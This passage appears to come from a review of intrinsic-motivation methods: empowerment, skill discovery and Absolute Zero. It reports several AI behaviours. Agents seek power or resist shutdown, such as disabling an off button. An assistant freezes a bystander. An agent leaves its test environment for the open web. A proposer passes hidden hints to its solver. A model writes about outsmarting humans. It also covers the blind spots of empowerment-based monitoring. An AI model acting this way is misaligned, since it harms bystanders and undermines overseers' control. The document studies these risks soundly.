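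The researchers gave each of these agents an exact model of its world, including how lava spreads, so the agents did not learn anything. The experiments therefore show how an empowerment-driven agent chooses to use its abilities when it already knows their effects. An agent that had to learn about lava from experience might have died in the process.

### Safety for the agent and power over others

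In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe the measure as a stand-in for preparedness. Most people, for example, would rather own a corkscrew even when they have no bottle to open. They also equate zero empowerment with an agent's death and say that maximising empowerment creates a natural drive to avoid dying. Later researchers have presented this drive both as a kind of safety and as a source of danger.

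Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, take the first view. They call a state intrinsically safe for an agent if the agent's actions there can lead to many different futures, because the agent can then act to prevent the bad ones. They mainly contribute a method for estimating empowerment from camera images without giving the agent a model of its surroundings. Neural networks learn a simplified description of the world in which a sequence of actions has a linear effect, and a standard algorithm then calculates the channel capacity.

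They tested the method on a simulated pendulum. With empowerment as its only reward, the controller learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it at the top, where small pushes can send it either way. They then trained a ball to travel between two halves of a box through either of two tunnels. The tunnel in the middle was narrow but close to the goal, while the other was wider and farther away. The reward had two parts:

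R = (1 for reaching the goal) + β × empowerment

As the researchers increased β, the ball more strongly preferred the wider tunnel, although the trip took longer. This supports the claim that an empowerment term makes an agent more cautious. It is weaker evidence of safety, because nothing in the box could damage the ball, and hitting a wall only reduced its movement. The argument also concerns only the agent's own safety. A robot with many ways to prevent outcomes that are bad for it may also have many ways to stop its owner from replacing it.

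Power-seeking is usually explained as instrumental: an agent acquires resources and avoids shutdown because these help it earn rewards later. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that an agent may also seek power as a direct result of a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open. They add that this concern applies even to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

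Their mathematics concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible futures, and earlier researchers had proved that its performance approaches AIXI's under suitable conditions. Hayashi and Takahashi rewrite one term of Self-AIXI so that it becomes part of an approximation to empowerment:

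variational empowerment = empowerment − D

D measures how far the agent's current behaviour is from the best possible behaviour. As the agent learns, D falls to zero and the left side rises to its maximum. The paper concludes from this that a universal AI maximises empowerment.

This conclusion is stronger than the equation supports. When D reaches zero, the approximation equals the agent's empowerment in its current situation, but this does not imply that the agent will move to situations where it has more. Hayashi and Takahashi argue for that step by describing an agent that chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward but different numbers of possible actions. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions, but this is true by definition. They report no experiments, and they assume unlimited computing power and an agent that already includes the true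 environment among its hypotheses.

Simulations with several agents offer some evidence about control over others. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), an agent had less empowerment when it interacted with another agent whose behaviour it could not predict, so it learned to keep its distance and avoid collisions. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), two physically coupled agents each maximised their own empowerment. They cooperated when they were about equally strong, but otherwise the stronger one came to dominate, even though neither was rewarded for dominance. An AI system far more capable than the people around it would resemble the stronger agent, though such a simple simulation cannot show how closely.

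The safety view and the power-seeking view are compatible because both describe a preference for keeping options open. A robot acts on this preference when it stays out of narrow tunnels, and also when it blocks the way to its off switch.

### Maximising someone else's empowerment

An AI system that maximises its own control may be dangerous, so a developer could have it maximise a person's control instead. *AvE* (2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment", proposed this for robots that do not know what their user wants. If heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway, for example, a robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could clear a path and let the person choose where to go. A reward for the person's empowerment favours clearing the path. The researchers tried the method with human users, which they believed nobody had done successfully before.

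A robot that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated 5-by-5 grids. A user and a bystander each tried to reach goals that kept moving, while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. The researchers measured effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and the later state when the person behaves as usual. This measure leaves out the search for the best possible choice of actions. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than it was with an assistant that acted at random.

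The study compared two kinds of assistant in 400 layouts. One maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's current goal and helped with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
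| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it didn't help the user. When the assistant could freeze people, it froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

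Yang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the large contrast in the last row. The goal-inferring assistant may treat the bystander's movements as interference and prevent them. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to freeze anyone. If this is correct, the low figure of 27% results from a modelling choice and not from concern for the bystander.

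The figures also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander, so a helper that merely ignores the bystander can count as disempowering. The bystander is still worse off than they might have been, but the helper has not actively obstructed them.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. Some actions increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. If the assistant chooses these actions often enough that the bystander's total loss exceeds any gains elsewhere, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. The theorem does not predict how often a given assistant will choose them.

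The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues ran preliminary tests of this in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The tests weighted both people equally, which is only one of many possible choices.

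### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a way to add up the power of a whole population. They replace channel capacity with a measure based on goals, because a person with many possible outcomes may still be unable to bring about the ones they want. For every goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the probability that the person attains it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is then:

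I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

The sum runs over all possible goals, so the AI system does not need to know which one the person has. Squaring each probability is the paper's preferred setting and gives extra weight to reliability. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance of attaining each of four goals has 0 bits, because the four squared probabilities add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and log₂ 1 = 0.

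A second formula combines the power of all the people in the population:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total falls to about −0.09. If both have 1 bit and one person loses it, no gain by the other can restore the total.

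Heitzig and Potham prove that formulas of this kind follow from a list of axioms, one of which is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one increases the total. The proofs do not show that the axioms capture everything people mean by power. Partly for this reason, the AI system maximises the measure only "softly", which means it favours higher-scoring actions but does not always take them.

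*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) connects this measure to the older one. It expresses a person's empowerment over a fixed period in bits, so that it can be compared with the number of bits needed to specify one of their possible goals.

Heitzig and Potham work out what their system would do in several small mathematical models. It would offer people a limited number of options, because too many lead to mistakes. It would also ask people to confirm their choices, and in an example where the person errs 10% of the time, it would ask once. It would usually let people pause it, unless they were too likely to do so or depended too heavily on its help. But in most cases it would disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently end its help. Maximising human power therefore removes the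 system's direct reason to resist shutdown, but it can still have an indirect reason, which is to keep helping people.

Heitzig and Potham list other possible side effects without analysing them formally. A system that does research for people might gain more power than they do if some of the findings are too hard for people to understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make cooperation harder. Their paper contains no experiments, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

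### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

The block-world program could count positions, but a language-model agent that browses the web reads text, and two different sentences may describe the same situation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces a method for such agents called EELMA. It uses four steps to estimate effective empowerment from records of what an agent did.

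1. The researchers let the agent work on many different tasks and record its observations and actions.
2. From these records, the program draws an observation, the action that followed it, and a later observation from the same run.
3. Neural networks convert the texts into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They learn to score how well the later observation fits what came before, compared with observations taken from other runs. One score uses only the earlier observation, and the other also uses the action.
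4. The program subtracts the first score from the second and averages the result over many examples.

The difference is large when knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to recognise, which means the action influenced that observation. The calculation doesn't use goals or task rewards. But the agent does need varied tasks, because an agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would score zero, however capable it was.

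Song and colleagues first checked their method, EELMA, on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values directly. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values, where 1 would mean that both ranked all situations in the same order. Rephrasing the observations in varied language barely affected EELMA but made a simple count of distinct texts far less accurate.

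The next test used WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and four models that are now well behind the best: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On three of the four sites, estimated empowerment had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 with task rewards. Across all sites together, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than the 0.16 reached by the best measure of how varied the agent's behaviour was.

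The overall result was weak for several reasons. On the shopping site, agents navigated easily but had to reason about prices, so more empowerment did not bring more success. On the imitation of Reddit, Qwen scored high on empowerment but did badly at the tasks. In 40% of its runs, it left the test environment for external websites, such as the real Reddit.

Another failure appeared in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents that use software tools. In its airline tasks, larger versions of Qwen scored higher on empowerment and succeeded more often. In its retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller versions scored higher on empowerment. They issued many kinds of invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted this variety as influence.

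Both high scores were errors as predictions of task success. For a developer looking for unrequested behaviour, the high score in the retail tasks was a false alarm, but the one on Reddit was useful because it pointed to the agent's ability to reach the open internet and its use of that access.

Song and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring more directly. They changed an online shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, which could remember one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The negative value comes from the approximation, since true mutual information cannot be negative. The password accounted for most of the effect, since the difference for usernames alone was not statistically significant.

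EELMA therefore identified logging in as a step that gave the agent much more access, although it had been given no information that logging in was important. But the agent needed to log in to do its work, so the test did not involve forbidden access. A developer also cannot work out from a difference between averages how many false alarms to expect from single actions.

Effective empowerment is also limited as a safety measure because it depends on what the agent does as well as on what it could do. An agent that knows a password but never enters it will not get a high score for logging in. The original definition would count that option, but calculating empowerment that way requires a model of everything the agent could do, which nobody has for a language model on the open internet. EELMA also does not capture influence that works through the beliefs and decisions of other people or agents,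 as Song and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that persuaded an employee to log in for it could go undetected.

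## Simulated robots that invent skills without a reward

Empowerment is high when an agent's later observations show which actions it took. Unsupervised skill discovery applies a similar idea to whole behaviours. The agent practises many skills and earns a reward when the states it reaches show which skill it is using. Simulated robots have learned to run, hop and do backflips this way, with no task reward. They have also learned to fall over, roll along the ground and enter areas that researchers had marked as hazardous.

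### Skills that a second network can recognise

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method, DIAYN. It trains a policy network, which controls the robot, together with a discriminator network, which tries to identify the skill the robot is performing.

At the start of each episode, the program draws a label at random, such as number 17 out of 50. The policy receives this number along with the robot's sensor readings, and the number stays the same until the episode ends. After each step, the discriminator receives the robot's state, but not the label, and assigns a probability to each of the 50 numbers. The higher the probability it assigns to 17, the more reward the robot earns. With training, the policy gets better at reaching recognisable states, and the discriminator gets better at recognising them.

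The labels mean nothing at first. But if the robot happens to drift left slightly more often under number 17, the discriminator starts to associate the left side with 17, and the policy then scores higher by going left whenever it receives that number. Because each network's training reinforces the other's, chance differences grow into separate skills.

The reward at each step is:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

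Here z is the label, s is the robot's state, q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With 50 equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.02. If the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln(0.9/0.02) = ln 45, or about 3.8. The reward is ln(0.02/0.02) = 0 for a blind guess and ln 50, or about 3.9, for complete certainty in the correct label.

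The formula doesn't account for what kind of state the robot reaches. Suppose skill 17 takes the robot to a doorway and skill 18 takes it to the bottom of a pit. If the discriminator assigns 90% probability to the correct skill in both cases, both skills earn 3.8 per step.

Two features of the method limit the robot's incentive to enter the pit. First, the pit has room for few distinguishable skills. Eysenbach and colleagues consider a case in which every skill ends in the same state, with all the robot's sensors broken. The discriminator can then only guess, so the reward is zero. Second, as long as the discriminator does better than chance, the reward is never negative, which gives the robot a reason to keep the episode going. The robot loses its remaining reward if a fall ends the episode, but not if it can sit in the pit and the discriminator can still recognise its skill.

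DIAYN also pushes the skills apart by rewarding the policy for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. A robot that moves at random near the states another skill visits will sometimes stray into them, making the discriminator more likely to misidentify its skill, so each skill earns more reward when it is well separated from the others. The discriminator uses states rather than actions because some actions have no visible effect. For example, an observer cannot tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup does not move.

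Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on three simulated bodies. The "half cheetah", a two-legged runner seen from the side, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The one-legged "hopper" learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, though never in a straight line. The paper also lists backflips and "face flops" among the results. The researchers had not specified any of these behaviours, and they say it would be hard to write reward functions that produce them.

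Some of the skills were useful. When a second program learned to choose among them, the cheetah jumped over hurdles and the ant visited points in a set order, two tasks that standard methods did poorly on. A developer can steer the search by restricting what the discriminator receives. If it receives only the position of the ant's centre of mass, for example, the skills have to differ in where the ant goes.

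### Rewarding distance

Without such a restriction, DIAYN's skills may hardly differ. Meier and Mujika point out in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* that a robot has dozens of sensor readings, and the discriminator needs only a few of them to identify a skill. They cite measurements of how much an ant's skill reveals about its speed in one direction. The figure was 0.07 when the discriminator received all the readings and 1.12 when it received only the ant's velocity. The reward also has a ceiling, which is 3.9 per step for 50 skills. A robot could earn almost all of that by holding one leg at a different angle for each skill, without going anywhere.

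Later methods reward distance instead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, explain the common formula:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y)

The skill z is now a direction on a map, and the program learns a function φ that gives every state a position on that map. The reward for a step from state s to state s′ is how far the step moves the robot in direction z. If a step takes the robot 0.6 units east and 0.8 north on this map, it earns 0.8 under the "north" skill, 0.6 under "east" and −0.6 under "west". Over an episode, these rewards add up to the distance between the first and last positions along z, so rocking back and forth earns nothing overall.

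The condition on the right prevents the program from raising the reward by stretching the map. No two states can be farther apart on the map than their distance d, and the methods differ mainly in how they define d. LSD uses the ordinary distance between two sets of state readings. CSD assigns longer distances to rarely seen changes. METRA, which several later studies use as their starting point, counts the fewest time steps from one state to the other. A raised leg may be only a few steps from the starting position, while the far side of the floor is hundreds of steps from it, so METRA favours running over posing.

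Methods that produce more capable robots also give them more opportunities to do something unsafe. In *COLLIE*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) compared DIAYN and METRA by letting a simulated ant explore a plane with four circular holes, which it was supposed to avoid. The score was the number of safe squares the ant visited minus the number of unsafe ones. DIAYN scored 4 and METRA scored 1,179. All the ground that DIAYN covered was safe, compared with 75% for METRA, but only because DIAYN's ant hardly moved.

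### Rolling, flipping and entering hazards

Kim and colleagues warn that skill discovery can lead robots to trip, roll or enter dangerous places such as pitfalls. They tested for rolling, flipping and entering dangerous places, but did not measure tripping. A four-legged robot trained with METRA got around mainly by rolling, which earned the reward because it covered distance but could damage a real robot. In another test, the researchers declared the left half of the floor hazardous and the right half safe, and METRA's robots tried to cover both.

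Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, built more detailed tests with five simulated robots: a point, a car, a racing car, a four-legged "doggo" and an ant. In Hazard-Room, the robot starts in the centre of a square room with four fixed hazardous areas, which its sensors detect, and has 200 steps to move around. The researchers sampled 1,000 skills from each trained robot and compared how much of the room the skills covered with how well they followed the rule of travelling far while staying inside the room and out of the hazards.

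With the unguided method LSD, the point and the racing car covered much of the room but followed the rule poorly. The other three robots met few hazards because LSD had not taught them to move around much. The test therefore shows unguided robots entering hazards in two of the five cases. A developer who saw only the low number of accidents in the other three could mistake the robots' limited movement for safe behavior.

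Push-Room measured how useful the robots' skills were rather than how dangerous. Each robot started in a corner and had 400 steps to push a box in the centre of the room. LSD gave the robots no particular reason to touch the box. When the researchers added a preference for moving the box far from its starting point, all five robots pushed it over more of the floor than they had with LSD.

These results suggest that the robots are indifferent to hazards rather than attracted to them. Luan and colleagues measured what share of the squares a robot visited were safe under several rules, with and without human guidance. DoDont (Kim and colleagues' method) and COLLIE are two forms of guidance.

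| Robot and rule | METRA (no guidance) | DoDont (adapted) | COLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stay in the northern quarter | 20% | 93% | 97% |
| Ant, stay inside a circle | 24% | 37% | 81% |
| Ant, avoid four holes | 75% | 83% | 91% |
| Four-legged robot with camera images, stay in the northern quarter | 21% | 76% | 88% |

In the first row, a quarter of the plane counted as safe, so an ant that walked equally far in every direction would score about 25%. METRA's 20% is close to that, and its results varied widely between training runs. An agent with a novelty reward may behave differently, because it can earn extra reward by entering hazards it has rarely visited.

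In an experiment by Meier and Mujika, an agent behaved in a way that looked like deliberate self-harm. Their method creates a series of reward functions, each of which rewards states slightly beyond those the agent's current skill reaches. It finds these states by having the agent act at random for a while after using its skill. In Montezuma's Revenge, random actions often kill the character, so the new states often showed fewer lives on the screen. The agent first learned to lose all its lives but the one in play, which took up the first 100 to 200 steps of each episode. The researchers solved this by cutting the life counter out of the image, which removed the agent's reason to change the number but also prevented it from seeing how many lives it had left.

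### What a marked hazard stands for

In most of these tests, a hazard is an area defined by coordinates. A robot that enters it is not damaged and can walk out again, and the visit affects only the researchers' score. Such tests can show whether a training method accounts for a rule about where to go, and how much guidance it needs to do so. METRA does not account for the rule, since nothing in its reward refers to it.

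The tests with marked hazards provide much less evidence about skills that are dangerous in themselves, such as picking a lock or copying a password. An ant that enters a hazard uses the same skill as an ant that walks across safe ground, and the danger comes only from the location. The tests contain no locks or passwords, so they cannot show how often skill discovery would produce abilities of that kind. But the formulas above would reward opening a lock if it made a skill easier to recognise or took the robot farther.

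A score also counts only the hazards that somebody thought of before the test, and people disagree about what counts as a hazard. Kim and colleagues treat flipping as unsafe because it could damage a robot, but a 2026 study of human labels presents backflips as one of the skills its robots were meant to learn.

### Guiding the search

Developers can write safety rules before training starts. Hussonnois and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses such rules, called safety-aware skill discovery. An extra network learns from the user's constraints which behaviour is unsafe and steers the search away from it. The method requires no human attention during training, but the constraints cover only the dangers the user knows about in advance.

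Rules can also interfere with the skills people want. Kim and colleagues gave METRA a hand-written reward for running, minus a penalty for flipping. The cheetah sometimes triggered the flipping penalty as it moved forwards, and it did not learn to run properly. A hand-written reward worked well for the simple rule about the left and right halves of the floor.

Their own method, DoDont, uses videos of behaviour to copy and behaviour to avoid. A network learns to tell the two kinds apart from pairs of successive frames, and its output multiplies the reward for distance:

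r = p(s, s′) × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

If a movement resembles the bad videos, p is close to zero, and the robot gains almost nothing from that movement, however far it travels. When the good examples were videos of running, the four-legged robot learned to run upright in all directions, although the videos showed only a few directions.

The paper's summary says fewer than eight videos, but most of the experiments used four good and four bad ones. In one test, the robot learned to run from a single good video and a single bad one. But to make the good videos for the cheetah and the four-legged robot, the researchers first trained expert robots for more than two million steps with the ordinary task reward. A developer without a robot that can already perform the skill would need footage from another source, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

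People can also give feedback while the robot is learning. In Human-Aligned Skill Discovery, a person compares two short clips and picks the better one. A network learns to give each clip a score that accounts for these choices. If the scores are A and B, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability:

P = eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

A clip with a score of 2 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. The learned score then becomes part of the robot's reward:

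r = α × (human preference score) + (reward for distance)

The weight α, 0.2 in most experiments, sets how much people's preferences count compared with variety. Hussonnois and colleagues tested the resulting skills in a simple round room with four hazards. A second program had to reach random goals by choosing a skill at each step, without any information about the hazards.

| Method | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
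|---|---|---|
| LSD, no guidance | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Human-Aligned Skill Discovery | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, variety second | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN, no guidance | 23.9% | 23.9 |

Guidance during practice reduced the hazard cost by almost half and made little difference to the number of goals reached. The third method was safer, but it reached far fewer goals because its skills covered less of the room. DIAYN had the worst results on both measures, so limited skills do not guarantee safety once another program combines them.

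Guiding the robots takes human attention. The simple room took 1,280 comparisons and the more complex environments took 2,800, mostly from a program that stood in for a person. With only 40 comparisons, the robots followed the rule about as badly as without guidance. The researchers also spent an hour making 1,400 comparisons themselves and used them to train a substitute judge. The resulting skills were similar to those learned from the program's comparisons, though less consistent.

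COLLIE needs less feedback. For most tasks, it used 40 clips of 20 steps each, labelled "good", "neutral" or "bad". It rates any other state by its distance to the labelled examples on METRA's map, where states a few steps apart lie close together. When real people gave the labels, the ant that had to stay inside a circle scored 361, almost the same as its 362 with simulated labels.

COLLIE's ants left some safe ground unexplored, especially the areas directly behind holes. Luan and colleagues attribute this to METRA, which rewards a robot for moving along its arrow but not for turning back behind an obstacle. They also tested an ideal version of the guidance, with the true rule written in by hand. Even with this version, only 37% of the squares that a simulated car visited among hazards were safe. Accurate information about people's wishes was not enough there, because the car still had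 to learn to act on it.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask people to watch clips and either assign each one to a category, such as running or jumping, or mark it as irrelevant. The robot then earns a reward for behaviour that fits the categories.

Labels scale better than comparisons when there are many kinds of skill, because a comparison is useful only if at least one of its clips shows the skill in question. If half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over four categories, a label has a 50% chance of being informative and a comparison has an 11% chance, according to the paper's formulas. With 16 categories, a label's chance is still 50%, but a comparison's falls to 3%.

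The main experiments used 1,400 simulated labels. In a trial with real feedback, the researchers provided 400 labels in about 20 minutes. The robot still learned similar skills, even though 30% of these labels differed from what the simulated judge would have given. They differed partly because people often accepted a path that ended just outside the target area.

Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns only skills that mean something to people, and they consider this desirable when the aim is aligned behaviour. The method also restricts which clips a person sees. To save time, the program predicts the category of each clip and discards those it classifies as irrelevant before a person labels the rest. With the one-legged hopper, only 2% of labels fell into a useful category without this filter, and more than half did with it. But a strange and possibly dangerous new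 behaviour fits no category, so the filter would tend to discard clips of it.

Hussonnois and colleagues (2025) found that a negative α can reverse the guidance and lead to skills that are contrary to human values. They give no figures, but the formula explains why. If the preference model scores a step into a hazard at −10, the robot loses 2 points for that step when α is 0.2 and gains 2 when α is −0.2. An unguided robot neither seeks nor avoids the hazard, but this one is rewarded for entering it. The better the model has learned to recognise what people dislike, the more reliably the robot will find it. A developer could reverse DoDont in a similar way by swapping the good and bad videos. Hussonnois and colleagues recommend always keeping α positive. An automatic check would catch an accidental minus sign but would not stop a developer who put it there on purpose.

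## Absolute Zero: a language model that writes its own training tasks

The simulated robots chose how to move, within limits that people could set. A language model can choose what to study by writing exercises and then attempting them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained several models this way. The models had already learned from large amounts of human text, but the new training used no problems or answers written by people. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, practised only on short computer programs but also became much better at mathematics.

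### Proposing, checking and solving

Developers usually train reasoning models on large collections of problems with known answers, which experts have to assemble. Zhao and colleagues doubted that experts could keep supplying enough problems, and thought an AI that surpassed people might learn little from problems written by humans.

Each exercise in Absolute Zero consists of a program, an input, and the output the program produces from that input. The model has to work out one of these from the other two. The table uses a made-up program that doubles a number and adds 1.

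| Task type | What the model receives | What it must find | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | Output | The input is 5, so the output is 11 |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input that gives this output | The output is 11, so the input could be 5 |
| Induction | Pairs of inputs and outputs, with a short message | Program | 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5, and 5 gives 11 |

Training repeats four steps.

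1. The model acts as the proposer. It sees up to six earlier tasks and a prompt that asks for something different, and writes a new program with an input. For an induction task, it instead receives an earlier program and writes ten inputs and a message to help the solver.
2. A program executor runs the code. The system rejects a program that crashes, uses a forbidden module, or gives different results when run twice. If the program passes, its output completes the exercise.
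3. The same model acts as the solver, and the executor checks its answer. In induction tasks, the solver sees only half of the pairs, and its program must also work on the other half.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model for both roles.

The first exercise was a program that returned its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without even this.

The executor and the prompt limit what the model can practise. The prompt forbids reading files and making network requests, and the system rejects programs that use any of 15 listed Python features, such as the module for starting other programs. The published list does not include networking modules. The exercises were meant to be self-contained puzzles, so the model had no opportunity to practise persuading people or navigating a computer network.

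### A reward for difficulty

To score a proposed task, the system has the solver attempt it eight times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

| Successes in 8 attempts | s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver can still manage, those it solves once in eight attempts, although Zhao and colleagues write that the highest reward goes to tasks of moderate difficulty.

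*Absolute Zero* also says that the model proposes tasks to maximise its own learning progress, but the formula measures difficulty rather than progress. It uses the success rate at one moment, whereas the learning-progress formula for robots compares two moments. Difficulty stands in for progress on the reasonable assumption that a model learns most from tasks it sometimes gets right.

This assumption can fail. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess among eight possible outputs. If one of its eight guesses is right, the proposer earns 0.875, even if the solver has practised on such programs for weeks without improving. The program would work like the noisy television in the maze, although it always gives the same output for the same input. The ban on Python's modules for random numbers and for hashing, a standard way to scramble data, removes the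 easiest ways to write such a program.

*CompassPlay* (2026) objects that two equally difficult tasks can differ in their training value. It describes a method called SOAR that measures progress directly, by training a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks and testing how much the copy improves on reference problems. This takes a lot of computation. In the CompassPlay team's version, 20 training steps took 109 hours of graphics-processor time.

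CompassPlay estimates the progress instead. It calculates the direction in which training on a proposed task would shift the solver's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the direction that would help with the reference problems. If g and h are these two directions, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

r = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The reward is 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, 200 steps took 95 hours, and the model scored 2.7 points higher in mathematics than with the Absolute Zero reward. But the people who pick the reference problems decide what counts as progress, so the model no longer directs its own learning entirely by itself.

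The new reward also had a loophole. In a version for proving theorems, the proposer received a reference theorem, and by the 75th round 96% of the tasks eligible for the reward were near-copies of it. The researchers suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by a novelty factor, which is zero for an exact copy.

The choice of reward may matter less than this work suggests. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and only prompted it for tasks, the model's overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks. Extra rewards for diversity and surprise made no significant difference. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving varied, checkable tasks, and only a little from rewarding the proposer for difficult ones.

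### From programming puzzles to mathematics

The main experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. On six mathematics tests, the general version's average rose from 27.5 to 38.4, a gain of 10.9 points. The Coder version, which had been trained on more code, rose from 23.9 to 39.1, a gain of 15.2. Zhao and colleagues compared these gains with those of six models that other teams had trained on programming problems collected by experts. Those models gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

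Part of this contrast comes from different starting points. Four of the six started from versions of Qwen already trained to follow instructions, so they had less room to improve: the standard instruction-trained version averages 37.0 on the same tests. The other two started from the same Coder model as the Absolute Zero Reasoner and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still less than a third of the improvement in mathematics that self-written tasks produced.

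*CompassPlay* reports three new runs with the Absolute Zero reward on the Coder model. The model's average on five mathematics tests rose from 40.5 to 47.7. The improvement was smaller than in the original work, even on MATH500, which both teams used and where the gain was about 7 points, compared with 18.6. The new runs lasted 200 steps, while the original settings list 500. A single run that trained only the solver averaged 48.0 on the five tests. The transfer from programming to mathematics is therefore real, but it does not seem to depend on rewarding the proposer.

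The model's practice tasks did not include mathematics, but the researchers hoped the practice would improve its mathematics and chose tests to check for this. A developer who inspected only the practice tasks would have seen thousands of small Python programs and could easily have missed the improvement in mathematics.

Larger models gained more. The overall score in the table is the average of the programming and mathematics scores.

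| Model | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 18.8 | 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 23.9 | 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 20.2 | 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 billion | 3.4 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower in mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter one, but after training it scored higher. Its initial score was a poor guide to its later ability, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a test before training to decide whether a model is safe to train this way.

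### Hints, shortcuts and the "uh-oh moment"

Some of the model's behavior was unplanned. While writing code, it often added comments that resembled step-by-step plans. The researchers tried removing comments from proposed programs to make the tasks harder, and performance dropped significantly. They suspect the comments had passed hints from the proposer to the solver, which made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. In another trial, they asked the model to build new programs from earlier ones, and it often wrote programs that only returned an earlier program's result.

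At step 132 of the run with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the model wrote, while planning a new task, that it should design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function". It wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and say that such training still needs oversight.

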